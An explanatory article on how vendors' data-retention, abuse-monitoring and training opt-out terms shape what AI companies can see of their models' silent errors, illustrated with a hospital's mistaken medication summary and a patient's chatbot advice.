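# How privacy terms limit what AI vendors can see of their systems' errors

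## What happens to a request and who can look at it

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release and keep learning about their faults afterwards, partly by examining what people ask and how the model answers. Privacy protections limit this examination in different ways. A contract may forbid the company to keep the text, a user may refuse to let the company train on it, and a data-protection law may restrict who reads it, so a company that has lost one kind of access often keeps another.

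The vendor is the company that develops the model and usually runs it. The customer is the organisation that buys access to the model and uses it. Content means the prompts sent to a model and the outputs it returns. Metadata is information about them, such as the time, the account and the length.

### From the hospital to the model and back

A doctor might click a button to get a summary of a patient's record before an appointment. The hospital's software gathers the notes, letters and medication list, adds an instruction, and sends the resulting prompt to the vendor's API (application programming interface), the connection through which other software uses a model. The hospital already has the record, but it has the exact prompt only if its programmers chose to log it.

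The request travels encrypted. The vendor's servers decrypt it on arrival so that the model can process it, and they also record metadata. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses the term "system data" for account details, usage statistics and other information that contains no customer content, and its promise to keep content in a chosen region does not cover system data. Somewhat oddly, OpenAI also counts as system data the template a customer uses to set the format of an answer. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, warns healthcare customers to keep patient details out of such templates, because Anthropic caches them separately and with weaker protection than messages. A patient's name in a field label would therefore have weaker protection than one in a message.

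While the model works, the content sits in the memory of the vendor's machines. The model itself keeps nothing. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models through its Azure cloud, describes them as stateless. But the vendor's system often keeps a cache, a set of intermediate numbers computed from the prompt, which saves work if the doctor asks a second question about the same record. Anthropic holds this cache in memory only. OpenAI may write it, encrypted, to storage on the machine that ran the model, for at most 24 hours. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google moves cached data to durable storage when memory runs short, also for at most 24 hours, unless the customer switches this off.

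Usually an automated system called a classifier also labels the content, for example as possible misuse. On Azure, it checks both the prompt and the output in real time. The result may be only a category and a score, which the vendor can keep without keeping the text. A request to summarise a patient's record should normally not be flagged.

After the summary goes back to the hospital, the vendor can still hold content in two forms. The first is the abuse-monitoring log, a temporary record of content and classifier results that the vendor keeps to enforce its usage rules. OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days by default. The second is what OpenAI calls application state, the data a feature needs to work. Sending the record as text through OpenAI's basic chat interface normally creates no application state, but if the hospital uploads the record as a file, the file stays until somebody deletes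 it.

At the hospital, the doctor reads the summary and perhaps saves it. Suppose it says that the patient has stopped taking a blood thinner that she still takes. The text is fluent, and the doctor has no particular reason to doubt it. This is a silent error, a wrong output that nobody notices when the model produces it. None of the steps described so far would catch it, because the request's metadata, including its length, are ordinary and the classifier tests only for misuse. To find the mistake, a person or a program has to compare the summary with the patient's record, and both are content.

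A vendor's ability to detect misuse by its customers is separate from its ability to learn that its model answered wrongly, and a restriction can damage one while leaving the other mostly intact.

### Six permissions

What a vendor may do with content comes down to six permissions:

- Processing in memory: the vendor's machines hold the content for as long as it takes to answer.
- Automated classification: software labels the content, and the vendor may keep the label.
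- Storage: the vendor keeps the content after it has returned the response.
- Human review: a person reads the content.
- Aggregate analysis: software summarises many conversations, so that staff see patterns and not individual texts.
- Training: the content becomes part of the data from which a later model learns.

The permission customers most commonly withhold is for training on their data, and vendors often withhold it for them by default. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it still stores that data in the 30-day log. Customers can also refuse human review while allowing storage. AWS's *Data retention*, part of Amazon's cloud documentation, includes a sample policy for organisations that accept storage for abuse detection but cannot let people read their content.

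A vendor can stop storing content and still classify it. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor does not store content after returning the response, with stated exceptions, but Anthropic still keeps the classifier results. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off both storage and human review, but may still check content automatically as it passes through. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* has a separate clause on aggregate analysis, under which the company may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the contract permits it. A hospital could remove that permission from its contract without changing the terms for ordinary storage.

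Vendors tend to keep classifying requests even when a customer has refused other uses of them. A vendor could store a chat history for the user's convenience without ever scanning it, but vendors have little reason to offer that. If the vendor runs the model, the customer has to let it process requests in memory. A hospital can avoid this by running a model on its own servers, and could still send the developer selected transcripts to store, read or train on.

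Customers who refuse data retention or human review sometimes lose access to a model. Anthropic requires 30-day retention by default for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and on Amazon's service it also requires that human review be possible. Claude Fable 5, one of these models, would be unavailable to a hospital that adopted the AWS sample policy.

Because these permissions are separate, readers can easily mistake a promise about one for a promise about another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) distinguishes them. The company does not retain prompts or responses, its staff cannot review them, and it does not train on them without an opt-in, but its safety systems still evaluate each interaction. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps conversations for 30 days and uses software to check them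 for misuse, but its staff cannot read them by default.

### Who holds the log

The same summary leaves different traces depending on how the hospital reaches the model.

The loosest case is a doctor who pastes the record into a consumer app on a personal account. The vendor holds the conversation and the hospital holds nothing, and may not know that it took place. On the consumer version of Claude, chats persist until the user deletes them, after which, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company clears them from its back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic says its employees cannot open these chats by default, except where the user shares one as feedback or the company needs to enforce its usage policy. (Whether the vendor may train on them depends on the user's settings.)

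With a business subscription, the doctor sees much the same chat window, but the vendor's contract is with the hospital. The vendor still keeps the log so that users can return to earlier conversations, but the hospital may set some of the terms. OpenAI lets organisations on its Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu plans control how long it keeps their data, and by default it does not train on business data.

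When a customer uses the API directly, as in the hospital example, the vendor normally keeps a short-lived log and the customer keeps whatever its own software saves. OpenAI's default is clear enough, but Anthropic's documents are not quite consistent. According to its help article on organisations' data, API inputs and outputs are automatically deleted within 30 days. According to its developer documentation, conversation content is not retained by default, except for Covered Models. A hospital would have to check its contract to see which applies. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven.

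Hospital traffic does not always run under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic directs organisations that handle American health records to a separate arrangement, built on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells them they do not also need ZDR.

The fourth route goes through a cloud reseller, so any logs are held by a different company from the one with expertise in the model. Amazon's model service, Bedrock, runs a copy of the vendor's software in accounts that the vendor cannot enter. AWS's *Data protection* explains that model providers therefore have no access to logs, prompts or completions. AWS retains nothing from many models, including Claude Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS by default keeps traffic for up to 30 days if a classifier has flagged it. For Claude Fable 5, AWS keeps all traffic for the same period,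 and its staff may review it. The content does not reach the company that built the model in any of these cases. Microsoft likewise does not share customers' prompts with OpenAI. A reseller's employee who came across the wrong blood thinner would be looking at an error in a model that another company built.

Google's arrangements are less clear. Google Cloud turns prompt logging off by default for other companies' models, but for those it designates "Advanced AI" it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and the model's developer may use automated tools to investigate them. Google also tells customers that they must enable sharing of their Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic tells the same customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools run inside Google's systems, but a hospital's lawyer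 would want written confirmation of that.

Which company holds a customer's data depends on who operates the service, not on who bills for it. Amazon and Google each also sell a version of Claude that Anthropic operates, and Anthropic's usual API retention policy applies to those versions.

Finally, a hospital can download a model that its developer has published, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and run it on its own machines. By default, the vendor then holds no log. Any record belongs to the hospital, whose IT department decides what form it takes, and the vendor learns of an error only if someone at the hospital reports it.

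On any of these routes, the customer may not have its own copy of the exchange. Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the British government's environment department, describes logs that record who made each call, when and from which address. Logging the content is optional. On Google's platform, the equivalent feature is off by default and writes to a database table the customer chooses. A hospital that never switched such logging on might keep the summary in the patient's file but have no record of the prompt that produced it. Everyone involved would then find it hard to reconstruct the error months later.

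### Why a vendor wants logs

Vendors most often justify keeping logs by saying they need them to enforce their rules. Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards, where each variation alone might look harmless. Human review of flagged text also helps, and Microsoft warns customers that its abuse detection may be less accurate without it.

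Debugging is another reason. When a Gemini model uses Google Search, Google stores the queries for up to three days and may use them to debug the systems involved. When a model uses Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days, also for reliability work. Customers who use these features cannot turn the storage off. Debugging here means fixing software that fails to do its job. An archived Anthropic privacy policy lists repairing "errors that impair existing functionality" separately from improving its services and conducting research. The wrong blood thinner probably doesn't count as an error of that kind, since every component did what its engineers built it to do.

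A third use is measuring quality, which means checking whether answers are right. This requires the content and something to judge it against. Feedback buttons partly meet this need, and Anthropic keeps the data attached to such feedback for five years. But a doctor presses thumbs-down only on a mistake she has noticed, so vendors can't learn of silent errors through feedback until someone discovers them another way. The last use is training, where the content itself serves as examples that may improve the next model.

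What a vendor may use a log for matters as much as how long it keeps the log. When classifiers flag suspicious activity on Google's ordinary models, Google may log the prompts solely to establish whether the customer broke the rules. A version of OpenAI's terms captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that archives such documents, allows employees to access stored API data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. An engineer could therefore look into a fault the hospital had reported, but nobody would have an obvious reason to open an unflagged summary that no one had complained about. The patient's record and the mistaken summary could both stay in a log for 30 days without anyone comparing them.

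A ban on storage would therefore change little for that error, though it might matter a lot for the attacker with hundreds of variations. For each privacy term, whether it comes from a contract, a user's setting or a statute, we need to establish which of these uses it blocks: enforcement, debugging, quality measurement or training.

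## Zero data retention: what it removes and what it leaves

Zero data retention (ZDR) covers less than its name suggests. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest" (on a disk or other lasting storage) after returning the response. Under ZDR, OpenAI leaves customers' content out of its 30-day abuse-monitoring log and ignores any instruction from the customer's software to save a response for later. Without ZDR, it may keep the logged content for longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if it needs the data to protect its services or other people from harm.

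Both promises cover only content. OpenAI counts the classifier outputs in its log as metadata, so its wording allows it to keep the label on a request after discarding the text.

The promises also apply only to certain products. Anthropic's ZDR covers its main API and Claude Code, its programming assistant. It doesn't cover the ordinary chat window on business plans, or the Console, the website where developers manage their accounts and try out prompts. If a hospital programmer investigates a bad summary by pasting the prompt into the Console, ZDR doesn't cover the patient's record in that pasted prompt. Anthropic also enables ZDR separately for each organisation, so a hospital group that opens a second organisation under the same account has to request it again. If a programmer signs in to Claude Code with a personal account, the employer's ZDR doesn't apply to that session, though administrators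 can require staff to use their work login.

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about its default retention, so its zero data retention (ZDR) terms may remove up to 30 days of text, or they may mainly commit the company to what it already does.

### Modified Abuse Monitoring

OpenAI offers a second control, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which, like ZDR, keeps content out of the abuse-monitoring log. It does not affect application state, whereas ZDR does, so features that save data still work as usual.

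The difference between Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR matters most in the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for generating text. Unless the customer's software turns storage off, OpenAI saves each response there for at least 30 days. It still does this under Modified Abuse Monitoring, but not under ZDR.

Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR remove the same text from OpenAI's abuse log, so they limit its ability to investigate misuse about equally. They differ in what they leave for investigating wrong answers. A hospital that used the Responses API on its default settings could still retrieve last week's summary from OpenAI's servers under Modified Abuse Monitoring, but not under ZDR. A hospital that picks ZDR because it sounds stricter may be giving up a record that was mainly useful to itself.

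Customers need OpenAI's approval to use either control and must accept additional requirements. They can then apply it to the whole organisation or to single projects, so a hospital could use ZDR for patient summaries and ordinary logging for a tool that drafts job adverts. Customers who want OpenAI to store data in a region outside the United States must first get approval for one of these abuse-monitoring controls, so a European hospital's content might be left out of the logs only because it wanted European storage.

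OpenAI also shifts some responsibility to customers who enable either control. They must ensure that their users follow OpenAI's policies, and must do whatever moderation and reporting the law requires. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags potentially harmful text and stores no content, can help. The clause covers misuse but doesn't require a hospital to keep transcripts or check whether the summaries are right.

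### What survives

Classifiers run on ZDR traffic much as they do on other traffic. Anthropic keeps the results of its User Safety classifiers, and it may store flagged text from ZDR customers for as long as anyone else's. Most of what Anthropic holds from these customers' ordinary API requests is therefore text that looked like misuse. An engineer who wanted to know how often Claude misreads medication lists would learn very little from this text, because it would rarely include routine summaries.

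OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. The company scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image its classifier flags so that a person can check it. A children's clinic that sends a photograph of a rash could in principle trigger the classifier by accident, and an OpenAI reviewer would then see the patient's photograph despite ZDR.

Both vendors also keep what the law requires, and both can withhold standard ZDR for certain models so they can look for misuse across many requests.

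A vendor can act on a label without having the text. When a Microsoft customer has turned off storage and human review, automated checks may still find signs of severe or repeated abuse. Microsoft may then slow or suspend the customer's access, or ask the customer to accept human review again. If the alarm was false, Microsoft would have no stored prompts to check, and the customer would have to show the error from its own logs, if it kept any.

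### Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon Bedrock customers can turn on ZDR by setting their retention mode to "none", and they don't need approval to do this for models that permit it. AWS then writes no prompts or outputs to lasting storage, and Bedrock blocks requests to models that require retention. AWS also warns that telling the Responses API not to save a response doesn't guarantee zero retention, because with some models AWS may keep a copy for safety review that the customer can't retrieve.

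In a June 2026 version of its abuse-detection page, AWS reserved the right to compile classifier metrics and share them with the companies whose models it sells. Anthropic might therefore learn that some traffic on Bedrock looked harmful without seeing the traffic itself. The European edition of the page makes an exception that lets AWS store and review images of apparent child sexual abuse. A cautious customer would assume that the exception applies in every mode.

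Microsoft's nearest equivalent for the models it hosts itself is also called modified abuse monitoring. By default, Microsoft's system may select a sample of prompts and outputs for review when it detects signs of abuse. Microsoft's main privacy page does not specify how long the company stores samples for human review, but *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's public forum, gives a limit of 30 days. Modified monitoring ends both the storage and the human review. Microsoft offers it only to customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme, and may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models. Approved customers can check that it is in place in their Azure settings, which show content logging as "false".

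Features that save conversations still do so, in the customer's own part of Azure. One of them, stored completions, lets customers collect real prompts and outputs and use them to test a model. A hospital could therefore refuse Microsoft's abuse review and still build up a set of summaries for its own pharmacists to check. (Claude is an exception on Azure, because Anthropic handles the data there under its own policy.)

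For zero data retention, Google Cloud lists the features that store data and tells customers to switch them off or avoid them. Its Interactions API, for example, saves prompts and responses unless the customer's software disables storage. Its Deep Research agent, which carries out long searches and writes up the results, keeps prompts and session data for seven days, and customers can't turn this off. Google Cloud may also store flagged prompts for up to 90 days under its standard online terms, but by default it exempts customers who have signed a Master Agreement.

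Google also uses the term more loosely than the others. For what it calls Google Frontier Models, currently a single version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work, it may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. It says these logs meet ZDR standards for Master Agreement customers because they stay inside the customer's environment and Google's staff do not review them. OpenAI and Anthropic define ZDR by whether the vendor stores the text, whereas here Google defines it by where the text is stored and who can read it. Google limits the use of these logs to safety and compliance with its terms, although a hospital might want them to trace an error.

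The table compares the main arrangements for ordinary text requests.

| Vendor and arrangement | Content stored | Results kept | Main exceptions | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR | None | Wording permits classifier outputs | Suspected child abuse images; files, batches and threads | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | None in the abuse log; some features save responses by default | Wording permits classifier outputs | Suspected child abuse images | OpenAI |
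| Anthropic, ZDR | None | User Safety classifier results | Flagged text, up to two years; legal holds; files and batches | Anthropic, for each organisation |
| AWS, mode "none" | None | Classifier metrics (June 2026 page) | Apparent child abuse images | None for models that allow the mode |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring | None for abuse monitoring | Not specified | Features that save content in the customer's Azure account | Microsoft, for eligible customers |
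| Google Cloud, ZDR checklist | None if the customer completes every step | Not specified | Google Search and Maps features; Deep Research; some advanced models | Depends on contract and model |

### A stored file

Suppose the hospital has ZDR and its programmers upload each patient's record as a file so that doctors can ask several questions about it. The vendor has to store the file for this to work, even under ZDR, though the customer can set an expiry date. Anthropic stated in an earlier version of its help article that it keeps such files regardless of the ZDR agreement.

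The same goes for batches, in which a customer submits many requests at once and collects the answers later. A hospital might use a batch overnight to prepare the next day's summaries. Anthropic keeps batch data for 29 days. On its older Assistants interface, OpenAI keeps each conversation, called a thread, until the customer deletes it, and then takes another 30 days to clear it from its servers.

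Anthropic's API does not block ZDR customers from using features that ZDR doesn't cover. The company treats using one as a choice to give up ZDR for that data, though the programmer who makes the choice may never have seen the contract. Under Anthropic's arrangement for American health records, by contrast, the API rejects most ineligible features with an error message, and on the Enterprise plan Anthropic disables the Claude Code features that need storage. ZDR customers of the ordinary API get no such warning, so they have to check their code against Anthropic's table of eligible features.

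Some features that ZDR doesn't cover have an easy alternative that it does. Anthropic's ZDR, for example, covers a PDF sent inside the message but not the same PDF uploaded as a file. The alternatives for quality testing are worse. OpenAI's evaluation service, which customers can use to test a model's answers, stores data until the customer deletes it and isn't eligible for ZDR. A hospital that wants to test summaries of real patients' records without leaving ZDR would have to build its own test system.

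### A feedback button

A doctor who spots a mistake may be able to report it with one click, depending on the product. Anthropic's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons appear in its chat products, which ZDR does not cover. In software the hospital built on the API, a feedback button does only what the hospital's programmers designed it to do.

When someone presses one of Anthropic's feedback buttons, the company stores the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company detaches the conversation from the user's and customer's identities before using it, and may then use it for research or training. This protects privacy but makes it harder to ask the doctor what was wrong. The stored copy also leaves out raw content from connectors, which let Claude read outside sources such as Google Drive. If Claude had fetched the patient's record through a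 connector, the person reading the feedback might see the summary without the record that contradicts it.

Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps the transcript for five years, according to its *Data usage*. For ZDR customers on the Enterprise plan, Anthropic disables features that need to store prompts, presumably including this one. Customers who have ZDR through an API key would be wise to turn the command off themselves if they don't want staff to use it.

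Claude Code also asks users how a session is going and records only their rating. It may then ask to see the transcript, but never if the user's organisation has ZDR. Anthropic can therefore see that these users are unhappy, but it has no transcript that might explain why.

Administrators can turn off the feedback buttons on Anthropic's business plans, and *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* describes a similar switch for the Console. They have good reason to do so, because one click by a doctor can put a patient's details in storage for years, whatever terms the hospital negotiated. But turning the buttons off also removes the easiest way to send the vendor a mistake that somebody has noticed, together with its text.

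### An outside tool

Models increasingly call other companies' software. Many do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. If the hospital connects its summary system to a drug-interaction checker run by another company, the model has to send the checker at least part of the patient's medication list.

The vendor's ZDR agreement does not bind the company that runs the checker. OpenAI warns that data sent to an MCP server falls under the retention policy of whoever operates it. Anthropic's MCP connector isn't eligible for ZDR either, so Anthropic keeps the data under its standard policy, and the server's operator may also keep it. When Claude fetches a web page, the site's publisher may log the requested address.

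An outside log could occasionally help explain an error. If the checker's records show that the model sent a list without the blood thinner, the mistake happened before the check. The hospital could ask for those records, but the vendor would have no right to them under its contract with the hospital.

### Reporting a wrong answer from last week

Suppose a pharmacist notices the summary's mistake about the blood thinner a week after the appointment, and the hospital reports it to the vendor.

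If the hospital used OpenAI's API on default terms, the exchange would probably still be in the 30-day log, where an engineer could check whether the prompt listed the drug and run the prompt again.

With ZDR, the engineer starts with metadata. From the vendor's records, the engineer might be able to confirm that the hospital's account made a request that morning, that the service was working normally, and that no classifier had flagged the request. But the engineer couldn't tell from this whether the model misread the medication list or never received it, perhaps because the hospital's software had cut the record short. If the hospital had uploaded the record as a file, OpenAI might still hold the record but not the summary, because ZDR stops it from saving responses.

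The hospital can supply the missing text if it kept a copy. The engineer would need the summary and the exact prompt, including any instructions the hospital's software added, and would want to know which version of the model answered. A hospital that never turned on content logging may have kept only the summary. Claude Code users are more likely to have the full text, because the program saves unencrypted transcripts on the user's own computer for 30 days by default, so a programmer under ZDR could usually find last week's session there.

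Before sending the text, the hospital would have to agree on a safer channel than a support ticket or remove the patient's details. Anthropic tells customers with its health-records agreement that it does not expect support tickets to contain patient information, and OpenAI classes support requests as system data, which it may store outside the customer's chosen region. But removing the details can also remove the cause of the error. If the model made the error because two medication lists had different dates, it might summarize a version without dates correctly.

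Even an exact copy of the prompt may not reproduce the mistake. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the engineer might have to run the prompt many times to see the error again. This is also true under default terms, but then the engineer would at least have the original output as proof of what happened.

If the hospital cannot supply the prompt, the engineer can invent patient records with similar features and see whether the model makes the same mistake. This could reveal a general weakness but couldn't establish what went wrong for this patient. The engineer also couldn't search other ZDR customers' summaries for the same error, because the vendor wouldn't have stored them.

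For an error like this one, ZDR matters most in the first month. If the pharmacist had noticed the mistake after six weeks, OpenAI would normally have deleted the exchange from its default log even without ZDR, and the investigation would have depended on the hospital's own records.

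## Training opt-outs and what they change

An organisation can negotiate zero data retention, while a person with a personal account has to rely on the settings menu, which usually includes a switch for training. Suppose the hospital's patient goes home and asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The chatbot says it is fine, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. Her settings determine whether the vendor may train a model on that conversation and, with some vendors, affect how long the vendor keeps it.

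Most vendors train on consumer chats unless the user objects. In a Stanford study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American developers, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Developers could also train on uploaded files and on health information that people disclosed in chats. The policies often left out essential information, and even complete policies would show only what companies allow themselves to do.

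Since then, the vendor of at least one large coding assistant has also begun training on users' data by default. Retention still varies widely. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, while Google deletes chats after 18 months unless the user chooses another period.

### What each switch turns off

OpenAI's training switch, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. *How your data is used to improve model performance* limits the opt-out to new conversations. Switching training off does not delete saved chats, which stay in the user's history until the user deletes them. OpenAI then normally erases them within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, with exceptions for security, legal duties and chats it has already separated from the account.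 A patient's question about ibuprofen would therefore be kept for the same length of time with training on or off.

Checks for misuse also continue after a user opts out of training. In its privacy policy for South Korea, OpenAI (2026) lists preventing misuse as a purpose separate from training. Even temporary chats, which OpenAI does not train on, may stay on its servers for up to 30 days for safety. When a court ordered OpenAI to retain users' data, OpenAI told consumers that the order didn't change their control over training.

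The switch doesn't cover voice mode or the working environment of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which each have their own control. There is also an exception for Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users more room for sensitive cybersecurity work. Even when the switch is off, OpenAI may use content from Daybreak sessions to improve its models so as to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. The closest exception for wrong answers applies only if the user sends feedback.

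Google uses one setting for its Gemini chatbot, "Keep activity", to control both saving chats and training on them. Terms.Law (2026), in an automated assessment of Google's terms, lists saving and training as the default. With the setting on, Google stores chats for 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. With it off, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the company keeps new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user sends feedback. Turning it off also prevents Gemini from connecting to Google Workspace, which includes the user's email and documents.

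Google's Keep activity switch also affects human review. When it is on, reviewers read a subset of chats, assess whether the answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who knew about blood thinners could catch the ibuprofen mistake even though the patient hadn't noticed it. Turning the switch off removes her future chats from this quality review, but not from safety review, which still uses human reviewers. Someone at Google could therefore still read her question, but they would be checking for misuse or danger and would have no particular reason to check the pharmacology.

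Google could keep some of her earlier chats after the change. If a person has reviewed a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user deletes her history. The settings also don't stop Google from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, makes Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) introduced training on individual users' data by default from 24 April 2026, but exempted business customers. Anyone who had already refused to let GitHub use their data for product improvement remains opted out. A new opt-out stops further collection and also binds related companies, including Microsoft. GitHub does not promise in the update to remove data it has already collected.

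GitHub's retention period for this data varies. It has said it may keep prompts, suggestions and surrounding code for up to five years, though often for less. Before the change, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot data* gave a typical period of 28 days for chats outside the code editor. It is unclear whether that period still applies to users who opt out.

| Personal service | Default | Retention with training on | Retention with training off | Safety review with training off |
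|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Until the user deletes the chat, then normally up to 30 days | The same | Continues |
| Claude | The user must choose | Up to five years | 30 days, probably counted from deletion | Continues where needed to enforce the usage policy |
| Gemini | On | 18 months, adjustable; up to three years for reviewed chats | 72 hours | Continues, including by people |
| GitHub Copilot | On | Up to five years, often less | Unclear | Not specified in the training terms |

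### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic differed from its competitors by not training on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*, a German news report. It changed that policy on 28 August 2025 with *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code used through those accounts, but not business plans or the API.

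New Claude users choose during sign-up whether to allow training on their data. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, while heise online presented it as an opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, but Anthropic's users had to see the question once, whereas a ChatGPT user may never open the menu that contains the setting.

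The choice also affects how long Anthropic keeps data, which is up to five years if the user allows training and the existing 30 days if not. The longer period applies only to new or resumed chats, so a conversation from 2024 would stay under the old terms until the user continued it.

The 30-day figure is easy to misread because the announcement gives no starting point. In the help article on consumer data described earlier, the 30 days start when the user deletes a chat. If both are right, a patient who refuses training and deletes nothing will still have her chats on record after a month. If she had read only the announcement, she would probably expect them to be deleted automatically.

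Users who allow training can also delete conversations, and Anthropic promises not to use deleted ones in future training. Deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

Anthropic said it wanted the data mainly to detect harmful content better while flagging fewer harmless conversations, and to improve future models at skills such as coding and reasoning. A refusal can therefore hinder misuse detection too. Anthropic's classifiers can still check the patient's chat, but the company has one fewer ordinary medical question for training them to recognize harmless conversations. The change in retention probably matters more for finding wrong answers.

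### Fewer training examples

Losing a conversation as a training example hides relatively little about errors. If a vendor trained on the patient's chat as it stood, nothing in the text would mark the answer about ibuprofen as wrong, and the model might even become slightly more likely to repeat it. A conversation helps to correct a model only when a person or software judges the answer, as Google's reviewers do when they suggest better responses.

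Vendors of coding assistants get some of these judgements without asking users for them. The data GitHub may use for training includes the suggestions that programmers accepted or modified. When a programmer rewrites a faulty line, the software can record the correction, but a chat contains no comparable record when a patient follows bad advice. An opt-out from Copilot may therefore withhold more information about errors per conversation than an opt-out from a chatbot.

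GitHub offers some evidence that such data helps. After adding interaction data from Microsoft employees, it reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It gave no figures, and acceptance is an imperfect measure of correctness because programmers sometimes accept buggy code.

The data also came from staff, so a vendor can replace at least part of what its users refuse to share. Microsoft's programmers are a reasonable substitute for other programmers but a much poorer one for patients on blood thinners. A vendor that wanted examples of those patients' conversations would have to recruit volunteers or pay clinicians to write them.

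### Missing from the research sample

Vendors also study conversations to learn what people use their models for, which helps them decide where to look for errors. The largest public example is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economic research team and the Harvard economist David Deming. It covers consumer use from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 to July 2025. According to OpenAI, the analysis drew on 1.5 million conversations, at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Software classified randomly selected messages, each with part of the conversation before it.

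The researchers excluded users who had opted out of training and those on OpenAI's business, enterprise and education plans. The classified messages therefore came only from people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans who had left training on. The sample, which the researchers call "representative" in the abstract, represents at most that group.

The exclusion affects the findings estimated from the sample, but not the total message count. Chatterji and colleagues counted messages directly across all three consumer plans and found about 451 million a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. They estimated from the sample that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% over the same period. If people who opt out use ChatGPT more for their jobs, perhaps because their employers worry about confidentiality, the true share of work messages in June 2025 was higher than the estimated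 27%. The same problem could affect an estimate of how often people ask about medicines.

A training opt-out need not have this effect. In its South Korean policy, OpenAI reserves the right to de-identify personal data and use it for research, and describes the training opt-out separately. The researchers could presumably have argued for including everyone. Their more cautious choice respects what many users probably think they are refusing, but it leaves the conversations of users who opted out of training out of the published results.

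It is hard to say how far this distorts the picture. There appears to be no public measurement of how many people opt out of training on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot, and no public evidence on who they are. Lawyers and doctors might opt out more than other people, or the same might be true of programmers who have strong views on privacy but mostly ask about everyday things such as recipes. The companies could answer part of this without reading any chats, because they know each account's setting and plan. They could publish how many people switch training off and whether those people send more messages than others.

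### Records that expire early

Suppose the patient takes ibuprofen for six weeks and then goes to hospital with a bleeding ulcer. A doctor asks why she took it, and she remembers the chatbot.

If she used ChatGPT and hasn't deleted the chat, it is still in her history regardless of her training setting, and she can show it to the doctor or send it to OpenAI. If she used Gemini with Keep activity off, the chat never appeared in her saved activity, and Google kept it for only 72 hours. After that, neither she nor Google would have a readable record of the advice unless she had sent feedback or copied the text. If she had left Keep activity on, she could still have found the chat within the default 18-month retention period.

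Other faults become visible only when someone compares conversations over time, as when a model starts giving unsafe advice on painkillers after a spring update. An engineer could check for such a change with five years of chats, but a vendor whose users had deleted their chats might have only the last 30 days. Anthropic justified the longer period partly by saying it would support safety improvements.

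If the vendor still has earlier versions of the model, an engineer who knows which question to ask can test them with it, without using any user's chats. Stored conversations help most when nobody yet knows what to look for, though somebody still has to search them.

### Feedback from people who have opted out

The patient might press a feedback button after turning training off. On ChatGPT, a thumbs up or thumbs down lets OpenAI train on the entire conversation despite the opt-out. Anthropic keeps feedback for as long as it keeps the chats of people who allow training.

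Google collects more when a user sends feedback with Keep activity off. It takes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, including any uploads and connected-app data in them. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its models. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

GitHub, by contrast, seems to keep opted-out Copilot users' code out of training even when they rate a response. It lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the data it may train on, but excludes the interaction data of users who have opted out.

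The exception elsewhere has a sensible basis, since a user who reports a bad answer is asking the company to look at it, and the company can't do that without the text. Google also says that human review is necessary to deal with problems raised in feedback and that the law sometimes requires it. These reasons justify collecting the reported conversation better than they justify collecting a whole day of chats. A user who reports a bad recipe may also be sharing a question she asked that morning about her blood thinner.

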